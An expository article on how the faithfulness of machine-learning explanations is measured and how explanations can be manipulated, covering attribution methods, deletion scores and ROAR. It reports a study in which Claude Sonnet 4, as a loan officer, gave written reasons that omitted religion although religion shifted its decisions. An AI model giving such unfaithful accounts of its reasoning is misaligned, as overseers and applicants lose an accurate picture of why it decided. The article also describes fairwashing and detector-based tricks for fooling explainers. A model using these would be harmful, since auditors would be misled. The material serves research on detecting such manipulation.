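# Measuring the faithfulness of model explanations and detecting manipulated ones

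## What makes an explanation of a model faithful?

Many machine-learning models have so many parameters that nobody can read from them why the model produced a given output. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, such as scores for how much each input counted, maps of the image regions that mattered, or written reasons. People treat these explanations as evidence. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs, a developer looking for the cause of an error, and a lender in the United States, who must by law state the principal reasons for turning someone down. All three need the explanation to match what the model did.

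A model's stated reasoning does not always match what drove its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and compared the decisions. In one pair that differed in religious affiliation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning never cited religion. Both times it discussed the debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in the two versions, but it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

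One flipped pair proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries, and the experiment took only one answer per version. But across all the applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance would very rarely produce (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷). The debt ratio may well have mattered, but religion also affected the decisions. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped gave religion as a reason, so someone reading the stated reasons would usually not have learned of its effect.

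### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work on language models had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator attached to a model and trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write plausible explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's own computation. For the opposite case, suppose an image classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A heatmap (an overlay showing how much each pixel counted) that highlights the water and not the ship would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a malfunction.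 Researchers can also confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They often score heatmaps by the overlap with a box that a person drew around the object, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a heatmap could get a perfect overlap while the model relied on something outside the box.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning.

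An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task. The highlights help because they carry information about whether the model is right, but they carry none about how it reached its answer.

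Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is far simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate on some inputs. Critics who look for such inputs will find them, and by 2020 a series of papers had rejected one method after another on this basis. Jacovi and Goldberg call this unproductive because they expect every method to fail such a test. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They leave how to measure the degree of faithfulness as a challenge to the field.

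### Attributions, circuits and words

Explanations come in several forms, and what makes one faithful depends on its form. A feature attribution scores each input feature's influence on one output; a heatmap is a feature attribution for an image. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They usually test such a claim by ablation, which means switching off or replacing parts of the network's activity to see what changes. Language models can also give explanations in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text rationales for an answer from the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The loan officer's remarks about debt were of this last kind.

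Feature attributions have the longest record of both measurement and manipulation, and five methods account for much of it.

**Input gradients** take the least computation. The gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, such as how fast the score for "dog" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A feature can matter a great deal even if the slope at that input is almost zero. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034.

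**Grad-CAM** is for convolutional networks, the classic design for images. The late layers of such a network produce a few hundred small grids, called feature maps, which record where in the image various patterns occur. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to the grid's values, then adds the weighted grids together. It sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image to make a coarse heatmap.

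**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the input features' shares add up to the output score.

**LIME** needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the input with some features masked, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The small model's coefficients are the attributions. A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation is called a surrogate.

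**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. It starts from a reference input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's attribution is the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly for d features takes 2^d evaluations, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples some of the combinations and fits a weighted regression much like LIME's.

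LIME and SHAP are perturbation-based explainers: they learn about the model by querying it on altered inputs.

### Why there is no correct answer to compare with

We usually can't test an attribution by comparing it with the right one, because no right one exists. Sarpong and Commey show why with a model that multiplies its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1.

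Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and the input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, x₁ already has its actual value, so adding it changes nothing and x₂ gets the full 1. The attribution changes from (½, ½) to (0, 1) even though the model and input are the same. Both attributions are correct, but the first compares the input with having neither feature, while the second compares it with having only x₁. The model doesn't determine which comparison a reader should want.

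People cannot supply the missing answer either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Human annotators can only give the reasons they themselves would have had, so a score based on those reasons measures plausibility. Such a score is misleading on the model's mistakes, where explanations matter most, because the reasons behind a mistake should not look like good reasons. In the laboratory, a researcher can plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the model uses it, but that kind of knowledge is rarely available for a model that somebody actually wants explained.

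Researchers measure faithfulness by proxy. They pick a consequence that a faithful explanation should have, for example that deleting the words it ranks highest changes the output, and compute a score for how well that consequence holds. Each proxy involves choices, such as what to delete and what to put in its place. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common proxies can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

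### Off-manifold inputs

Like LIME and SHAP, many of these proxies have the problem that they query the model on inputs that never occur, such as a photograph with random pixels blanked out or a credit record that gives a 22-year-old thirty years in the same job. Such inputs are called off-manifold because they fall outside the manifold, the region of the input space where real data lie. The model still returns a number for them, but that number is extrapolation, because training adjusts the model's outputs only on the training data.

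This is also why two models can agree on all real data and differ elsewhere. Go back to the two features, let them be yes-or-no facts about an applicant, and suppose that in the real population they always go together, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur. Compare the model that multiplies them with one that looks only at the first:

| Input | Occurs in real data? | Output of x₁x₂ | Output of x₁ |
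|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 |

No test on real applicants can distinguish these models, but SHAP can because it queries the last two rows. With (0, 0) as the reference, it gives (½, ½) for the multiplying model and (1, 0) for the other. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but many are strongly correlated, and an image has thousands of such features.

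Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains such models differently. If "the same predictions" means the same on real data, SHAP is unfaithful by this standard, because it explains the two models differently. If it means the same on every conceivable input, the two models are different functions and deserve different explanations. The second reading seems closer to "what the model actually does", but it makes the explanation of a decision about a real person depend on how the model would treat people who do not exist. Whoever controls the model can change that behaviour without changing any real decisions.

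### Where manipulation can happen

The loan officer's account of itself was incomplete, but there is no sign that anyone made it so on purpose. A manipulated explanation is one that somebody has deliberately made misleading. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on attacks that manipulate explanations and on defences against them. It sorts the attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the explanation itself.

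The most common attack on explanations of single predictions is to change the input. The attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph step by step in the direction that changes the heatmap most, while keeping the total change too small to see and the predicted class the same. The picture still looks like a dog and the classifier still outputs "dog", but the heatmap is drastically different. It is not clear that the new heatmap is unfaithful. Baniecki and Biecek trace the weakness to the network, whose behaviour is itself that sensitive to tiny changes. The heatmap may therefore be accurate for the altered picture and still mislead anyone who uses it to understand how the classifier recognises dogs.

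An attacker who owns the model can alter the model instead, making its explanations look harmless without changing its decisions. Perturbation-based explainers are an easy target because many of their queries are off-manifold, meaning that they don't resemble real data. The owner trains a detector to send these queries to a harmless model, while real cases still go to the biased one. In one such experiment, the biased model predicted violent crime from the racial make-up of communities, but SHAP's explanations ranked an irrelevant feature first.

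The provider of an explanation can also choose what to show without changing the input or the model. A company that receives requests for reasons can answer with the explanation of a fair-looking surrogate. Doing this to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Because real features carry overlapping information, a surrogate that leaves out race can match the model's decisions closely, about as well as one that includes it. Baniecki and Biecek report experiments in which users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect the substitution. A provider can also choose a convenient reference input instead of substituting a surrogate. With (1, 0) as the reference, the correct attribution for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is (0, 1), so a lender who wants to avoid discussing the first feature can pick that reference, calculate the attribution correctly, and report that the feature contributed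 nothing.

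## How is faithfulness scored by removing or changing inputs?

Most faithfulness scores for feature attributions are sensitivity-based, meaning that they alter part of the input and measure how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, changing the features it ranks highest should change the output a lot, and changing the rest should change it little. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) counted 362 publications on evaluating explanations automatically and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, though not all of these concern faithfulness.

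In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's output, usually a probability, for the class it predicted on the full input x. That class stays fixed when the input changes, so if the model classified a review as positive, s remains the probability of "positive" however the text is changed.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores for rationales, which are snippets of the input offered as the reason for an output. For a rationale R:

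comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the tester deletes the rationale. A high value is good because it suggests that the model relied on those words. A negative value means that the model's confidence rose without them. Sufficiency measures the drop in confidence when the tester deletes everything except the rationale. A low value is good because it means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the output.

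These two scores can prefer different explanations of the same output. Take an invented model that reads the film review "excellent, never dull" and outputs the probability that it is positive:

| Text the model reads | Output |
|---|---|
| excellent, never dull | 0.9 |
| excellent | 0.8 |
| never dull | 0.8 |
| dull | 0.2 |
| excellent, never | 0.3 |

Suppose one explanation is the word "excellent" and another is "dull". The model scores "excellent" alone at 0.8, for a sufficiency of 0.1, and "dull" alone at 0.2, for a sufficiency of 0.7. Lower sufficiency is better, so "excellent" ranks first on this measure. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, reverses the ranking. Deleting "excellent" leaves "never dull", which scores 0.8, so the comprehensiveness is only 0.1. Deleting "dull" leaves "excellent, never", which the model treats as a negation and scores at 0.3, for a comprehensiveness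 of 0.6.

Both results are correct. "Excellent" is enough on its own for a positive verdict, but the verdict doesn't depend on it, because "never dull" works almost as well. "Dull" is far from enough on its own, but the verdict doesn't hold without it. An explanation that only lists important words doesn't specify whether they are sufficient for the verdict or necessary for it.

Common scores can reverse each other's rankings even without a word like "never" that reverses the meaning of its neighbours. Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the output. For this model, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, infidelity, each rank a different explanation first.

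Many methods give every word a number instead of selecting a snippet. DeYoung and colleagues turned these numbers into rationales by taking the highest-ranked words. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also averaged the faithfulness scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They scored random rankings for comparison, because the scores depend on the model and the text as well as the explanation.

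On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, input gradients 0.142, the model's attention weights (its internal weighting of the words) 0.129, and random rankings 0.058. Attention agreed most with the passages that human annotators had marked, at 0.417, followed by gradients at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280. Among these three, the more plausible methods were therefore less faithful by this measure. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but on the other, a collection of long reports of medical trials, it got 0.006, hardly more than the random rankings' −0.001.

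### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an attribution's numbers only to rank the words. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. They treat the attribution φ as a prediction. If somebody subtracts a change I from the input, the output should fall by φ·I, which is each feature's attribution times its change, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

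infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

A lower score is better. When the change deletes words, I is 1 for each deleted word and 0 for the others, so the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' attributions.

In the film review, deleting "excellent" lowers the output by 0.1 and deleting "dull" lowers it by 0.6. An attribution that gives them 0.1 and 0.6 has zero infidelity if the tester tries only those two deletions. The tester could also delete two pairs of words. Deleting "excellent" and "never" leaves "dull" and lowers the output by 0.7, so "never" would need an attribution of 0.6. Deleting "never" and "dull" leaves "excellent" and lowers the output by 0.1, so "never" would need −0.5. No attribution can match all four deletions, and the one with the smallest average error depends on how often the tester tries each.

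Yeh and colleagues let the tester choose how to change the input. The tester might replace the whole input with a reference such as a black image, replace only a subset of features, or draw the reference at random. They show that many existing explanation methods amount to minimising infidelity for a particular choice of changes. This unifies the methods, as they claim, but it also means that the choice of changes can decide which method scores best.

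A related score, faithfulness correlation, replaces the features in random subsets of a fixed size with reference values, then computes the correlation between the resulting falls in the output and the sums of the subsets' attributions. Doubling every attribution leaves this correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. The same name can refer to different formulas. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) writes out ten faithfulness scores in one notation and defines infidelity as a correlation of this sort rather than a squared error.

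### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion, the usual scores for heatmaps. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and plots the model's output. If the heatmap is good, the output drops early, so the area under the curve is small. For insertion, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is good, the output rises early, so the area is large.

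A ranking can get a worse deletion score than another even if its first deletion lowers the output far more. In the film review, deleting "dull" and then "never" takes the output from 0.9 to 0.3 and back up to 0.8. Deleting "excellent" and then "never" takes it from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.2. Both curves end at the same point, the empty text, but the second has the smaller area under it, so the ranking that starts with "excellent" gets the better score.

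A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops in the output instead of the output that remains. The original version, for images, replaces 9 × 9 pixel blocks with random values. DeYoung and colleagues used the same name for their averages over the top 1% to 50% of words.

### Prediction gaps

A tester can't simply delete the income from a credit record, because the model expects a number there. Two scores for such data add random noise instead. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds it to the k highest-ranked features and holds the others fixed. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the reverse:

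PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ has noise in the top k features

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ has noise in all the other features

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Testers usually repeat the calculation for several values of k and report the area under the resulting curve.

Because of the vertical bars, rises and falls in the prediction both add to PGI and PGU. Suppose adding noise to the income raises a predicted risk from 0.5 to 0.7 half the time and lowers it to 0.3 the other half. The average change is zero, but the PGI is 0.2.

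### Does the output fall because the input looks strange?

The main objection to all these scores is that the altered inputs, such as the review "excellent, never", are often off-manifold, meaning unlike the model's training data. If the output falls on such an input, the missing features may have been important, or the input may just be unfamiliar to the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They took a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. Then they trained new networks on photographs blanked in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently held enough information for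 most of the original accuracy, so missing information cannot explain most of the fall to 0.5%. A random heatmap scored by that fall would have looked like an excellent explanation.

Some scores use inputs that are further off-manifold than others. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because a deletion test starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas an insertion test starts from an artificial image, which in that paper is all black. Deletion favours heatmaps that sharply pick out a small region, while insertion favours more spread-out ones because they restore useful secondary information sooner.

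Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make a more basic objection to PGI and PGU. They think that the explanation of a real case shouldn't depend on how the model treats invented ones. They also point out that perturbation-based explainers such as LIME and SHAP already assume that a feature matters if changing it artificially moves the output. A score that makes the same assumption may simply favour the explainers that share it. (Their alternative, AXE, asks how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output on the dataset itself.)

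LIME and comprehensiveness both work by deleting words. LIME's good results in DeYoung and colleagues' evaluation are therefore weaker evidence that it describes how the model handles ordinary text, though they still matter if the reader wants to know what deletion would do.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to separate missing information from strangeness: retrain the model on the altered data, so that blanked pixels are no longer unusual. They called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

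1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over to even out chance.
4. Measure their accuracy. The better the heatmap, the more the accuracy should fall.

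One study tested 18 variants of heatmap methods on three image collections. Its controls were random rankings and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture without using the model.

Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, the three basic methods, all did badly. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided Backprop discards negative signals on the way back through the network. On all three collections and at every percentage, removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. The methods were also no better than the edge filter, although they had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

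Two refinements, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than a random ranking. Both compute heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the heatmap values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the values. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, did no better than a random ranking.

ROAR can't quite show that gradients are unfaithful, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it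 finds the features a particular model uses.

In the earlier example, two yes-or-no facts about an applicant always go together, and the model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first fact is correct. But if we remove that fact from the data and retrain, the new model learns to make the same decisions from the second fact, with no loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages and watching for the point where accuracy drops because every copy of the information has gone. Here accuracy drops only when both facts are gone, so a ranking that correctly puts the first fact above the second produces the same curve as one that reverses them.

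The difference also affects the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Each case had 16 features, generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the model had to tell whether z was positive. The vector a was zero except in the first four places, so only four features contained any trace of z. The noise η was common to all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 "uninformative" ones first. Without retraining, accuracy quickly fell. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

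But a linear model fitted to these data uses the 12 features. They contain the shared noise η, so the model can subtract that noise from the four features that contain z. Accuracy falls when the 12 are removed because the model depended on them for this subtraction. Retraining restores accuracy because the new model can cancel the noise with the four features alone. ROAR correctly identifies which features hold information about z, but the test without retraining better reflects what the first model did.

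Retraining brings other problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a heatmap covers a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap, and a network trained on such images could learn to recognise that shape. Removing the pixels marked by an accurate heatmap might then reduce the network's accuracy very little.

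ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since every method needs new training runs at every percentage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) therefore limits its ROAR test to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better than these, and slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps gave it an advantage, and when they smoothed InputIBA's heatmaps, the two methods' results became similar.

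Smoothing adds no information about the model, so a score that rises with smoothing partly measures something other than faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies this as ROAR's persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. Redundancy between neighbouring pixels probably contributes, because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours of nearly the same colour, while removing a solid patch takes out the neighbours too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful refinements appeared to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels spread more widely across the image.

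### Replacing features with realistic values

A tester can also make the alterations less strange instead of adapting the model to them. A fixed grey or black is an unusual value for most pixels, so in-distribution replacement fills each gap with a value that fits the data better, such as a mixture of the neighbouring colours with a little noise. The best-known protocol of this kind is ROAD, from 2022. It queries the original model, so it needs no new training and avoids the objection that the test measures a different model.

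However, the better a realistic replacement fits its surroundings, the more of the removed information it may put back. With the two facts that always go together, the only realistic value for the first is the one that matches the second. An actual applicant already has that value, so replacing it changes nothing and both facts are scored as irrelevant, although the model uses one of them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also finds the same bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAD.

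Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them together. With these networks, the tester can instead use attention masking, which excludes a patch from the attention computation so that no replacement value is needed. This removes the strange colours, but a scan with half its patches missing is still an unusual input.

### How the choices changed the verdict on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They used a transformer that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. They deleted patches in steps of 5%, starting with those a heatmap ranked highest, and computed the area under the curve of the model's confidence.

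They did this with four kinds of deletion. "Black" and "white" set the patch to values far outside the range of any scan in the test set. A third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself, and the fourth was attention masking. The results below include a random order and four of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, while Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with attention weights. Lower is better:

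| Order of deletion | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method comes within 0.01 of the random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats random by 0.095 and Grad-CAM beats it by 0.176. The heatmaps are the same in both columns. The biggest change is in the random row, which drops from 0.512 with attention masking to 0.355 with black patches. Consistent with the off-manifold objection, black patches cut the model's confidence wherever they are placed, which leaves little room for a good heatmap to do better.

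The top-scoring method also depends on how patches are removed. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 with black patches, Grad-CAM leads by 0.004 with patches set to the scan's minimum value and by 0.010 with white patches, and the two tie under attention masking. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every case, so these differences are not evidence that either method is better, although reporting only one removal method could make it seem that way.

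The target class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, such as "malignant", whereas plain attention weights aren't specific to any class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-neutral versions of the gradient-based heatmaps by averaging them over the three classes. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, so Grad-CAM was 0.071 better than attention with a target class and 0.068 worse without one. Grad-SAM's area changed little, from 0.412 to 0.403.

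Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class rather than from a better way of explaining. That seems right for a comparison between class-specific and class-neutral methods, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The class-neutral versions also use absolute gradients, whereas the originals discard negative values, and this change alone may have hurt Grad-CAM. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and it is unclear whether the same rankings would hold for a stronger one. Poolpol and colleagues note that the result could also depend on patch size and on whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted or the true class, but they did not test the effect of varying either.

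## Why do faithfulness scores disagree, and how are they tested?

In the breast-scan experiment, different ways of blanking a patch produced different rankings of the same heatmaps. Evaluators must also choose among many metrics, and the field still has no agreed standard for doing so. Dembinsky and colleagues' survey includes 41 groups of metrics, which cover seven desirable properties of explanations. Earlier reviews each listed between 10 and 90 metrics.

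The same explanation can come first on one faithfulness score and last on another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of a model's prediction for one film review. LIME's explanation came last on sufficiency but first on a score that measures what fraction of the top-ranked words a tester must delete before the predicted class changes. The reverse was true for a method that deletes one word at a time. Scores for natural-language explanations also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two scores gave different results on about 48% of a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four language models.

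### How far the scores agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed a distinction from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. Checking the validity of a faithfulness score directly requires knowing the right heatmaps. The researchers tested reliability instead, because an unreliable score can't be valid.

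They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images with four methods: input gradients, gradients multiplied by the pixel values, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which resembles LRP. An edge detector that ignores the model served as a control.

One of their scores was the area over the perturbation curve, which they computed in two ways. One version deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, which should lower the output a lot, and the other deletes the lowest-ranked first, which should lower it little. The two versions ranked the explanation methods in opposite orders. When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, gradients times pixel values came top if deleted pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP came top if they were replaced with random colours. When the lowest-ranked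 pixels were deleted first, gradients times pixel values came last, and the edge detector was one of the two best.

The edge detector did well because it gives its lowest ranks to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over plain sky barely changes a classifier's output. SHAP and gradients times pixel values did badly because they give negative numbers to pixels that count against the class, which ranks those pixels below irrelevant ones. Removing evidence against a class should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which presumably left no room for a rise. On images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random order again.

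The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. This variation makes an average over a test set a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for the next image. It doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because one method may really explain pictures of frogs better than pictures of ships.

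Different scores also agreed poorly about which of a method's heatmaps were good. A third score changes one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in the output with the pixels' attributions. Its correlation with the highest-first score ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for input gradients. Even two versions of the highest-first score that used different fill colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

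These results come from one small network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as evidence that scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Shanklin and colleagues cite a later paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023), as documenting the same problem.

### Three choices in every score

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreements by taking the scores apart. Anyone who designs such a score has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They analyse eight scores in this way:

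| Score | Altered inputs | Response that counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Output falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top-ranked features replaced | Output falls | Average |
| PGI | Noise in the top features | Output moves either way | Average |
| Sufficiency | All but the rationale deleted | Output stays high | One comparison |
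| Insertion | Top features restored to a blurred copy | Output is high | Average |
| PGU | Noise in the other features | Output hardly moves | Average |
| Infidelity | Any changes the tester chooses | Fall matches the attributions' prediction | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets replaced | Falls follow the subsets' total attributions | Correlation |

ROAR doesn't fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

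Their four-feature model shows how these choices reverse rankings. Its output is 20 when all four features are present. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions. For infidelity, the tester deletes one feature at a time.

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
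| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the explanation in the top row predicts the effects of these deletions perfectly. But its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own, which gives it the worst sufficiency. The explanation in the bottom row selects the other two features. Deleting those leaves only the top row's pair, so the output falls from 20 to 1, which gives the bottom row the best comprehensiveness of the three.

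Scores that share most of these choices should agree more. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three faithfulness scores for the written reasoning of language models. The scores use the same interventions and differ only in how they measure the response. The correlations between them were at least 0.67 for every intervention.

### Measurement error or different questions?

Faithfulness scores may disagree because they are all imperfect measurements of one quantity. In that case, evaluators should find out which scores are off, improve them until they converge, and perhaps average them in the meantime. Or evaluators who use different scores may be asking different questions about the model. Then better measurement won't make the scores converge, and an average of them may not answer any question, so evaluators have to pick the score that fits what the explanation will be used to claim.

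Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reading. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and highlighting a word, as in the film review, leaves open whether the word is necessary or sufficient. Both questions have exact answers for a given model. In the four-feature example, the rankings conflict even though every number is computed correctly.

They also consider whether their eight scores disagree because people define faithfulness differently. One definition might require, for example, that the model's internal computation run through the highlighted features. They reject this possibility because all eight scores measure faithfulness using the model's outputs. But their scheme only admits scores that do so, so the scores share this feature partly by design.

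Measurement error probably still accounts for some of the disagreement. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, which method scored best depended on whether the tester replaced pixels with an average colour or a random one, a choice that people asking whether a heatmap is faithful rarely care about. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the replacement value can be either a technical detail or part of the question, depending on the setting.

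Tomsett and colleagues advise evaluators to use several scores. Sarpong and Commey give the same advice and add that evaluators should report the disagreements. This is sensible whether or not the scores measure the same property, but if they don't, readers also need to know what each one measures.

### Explaining why a lender refused credit

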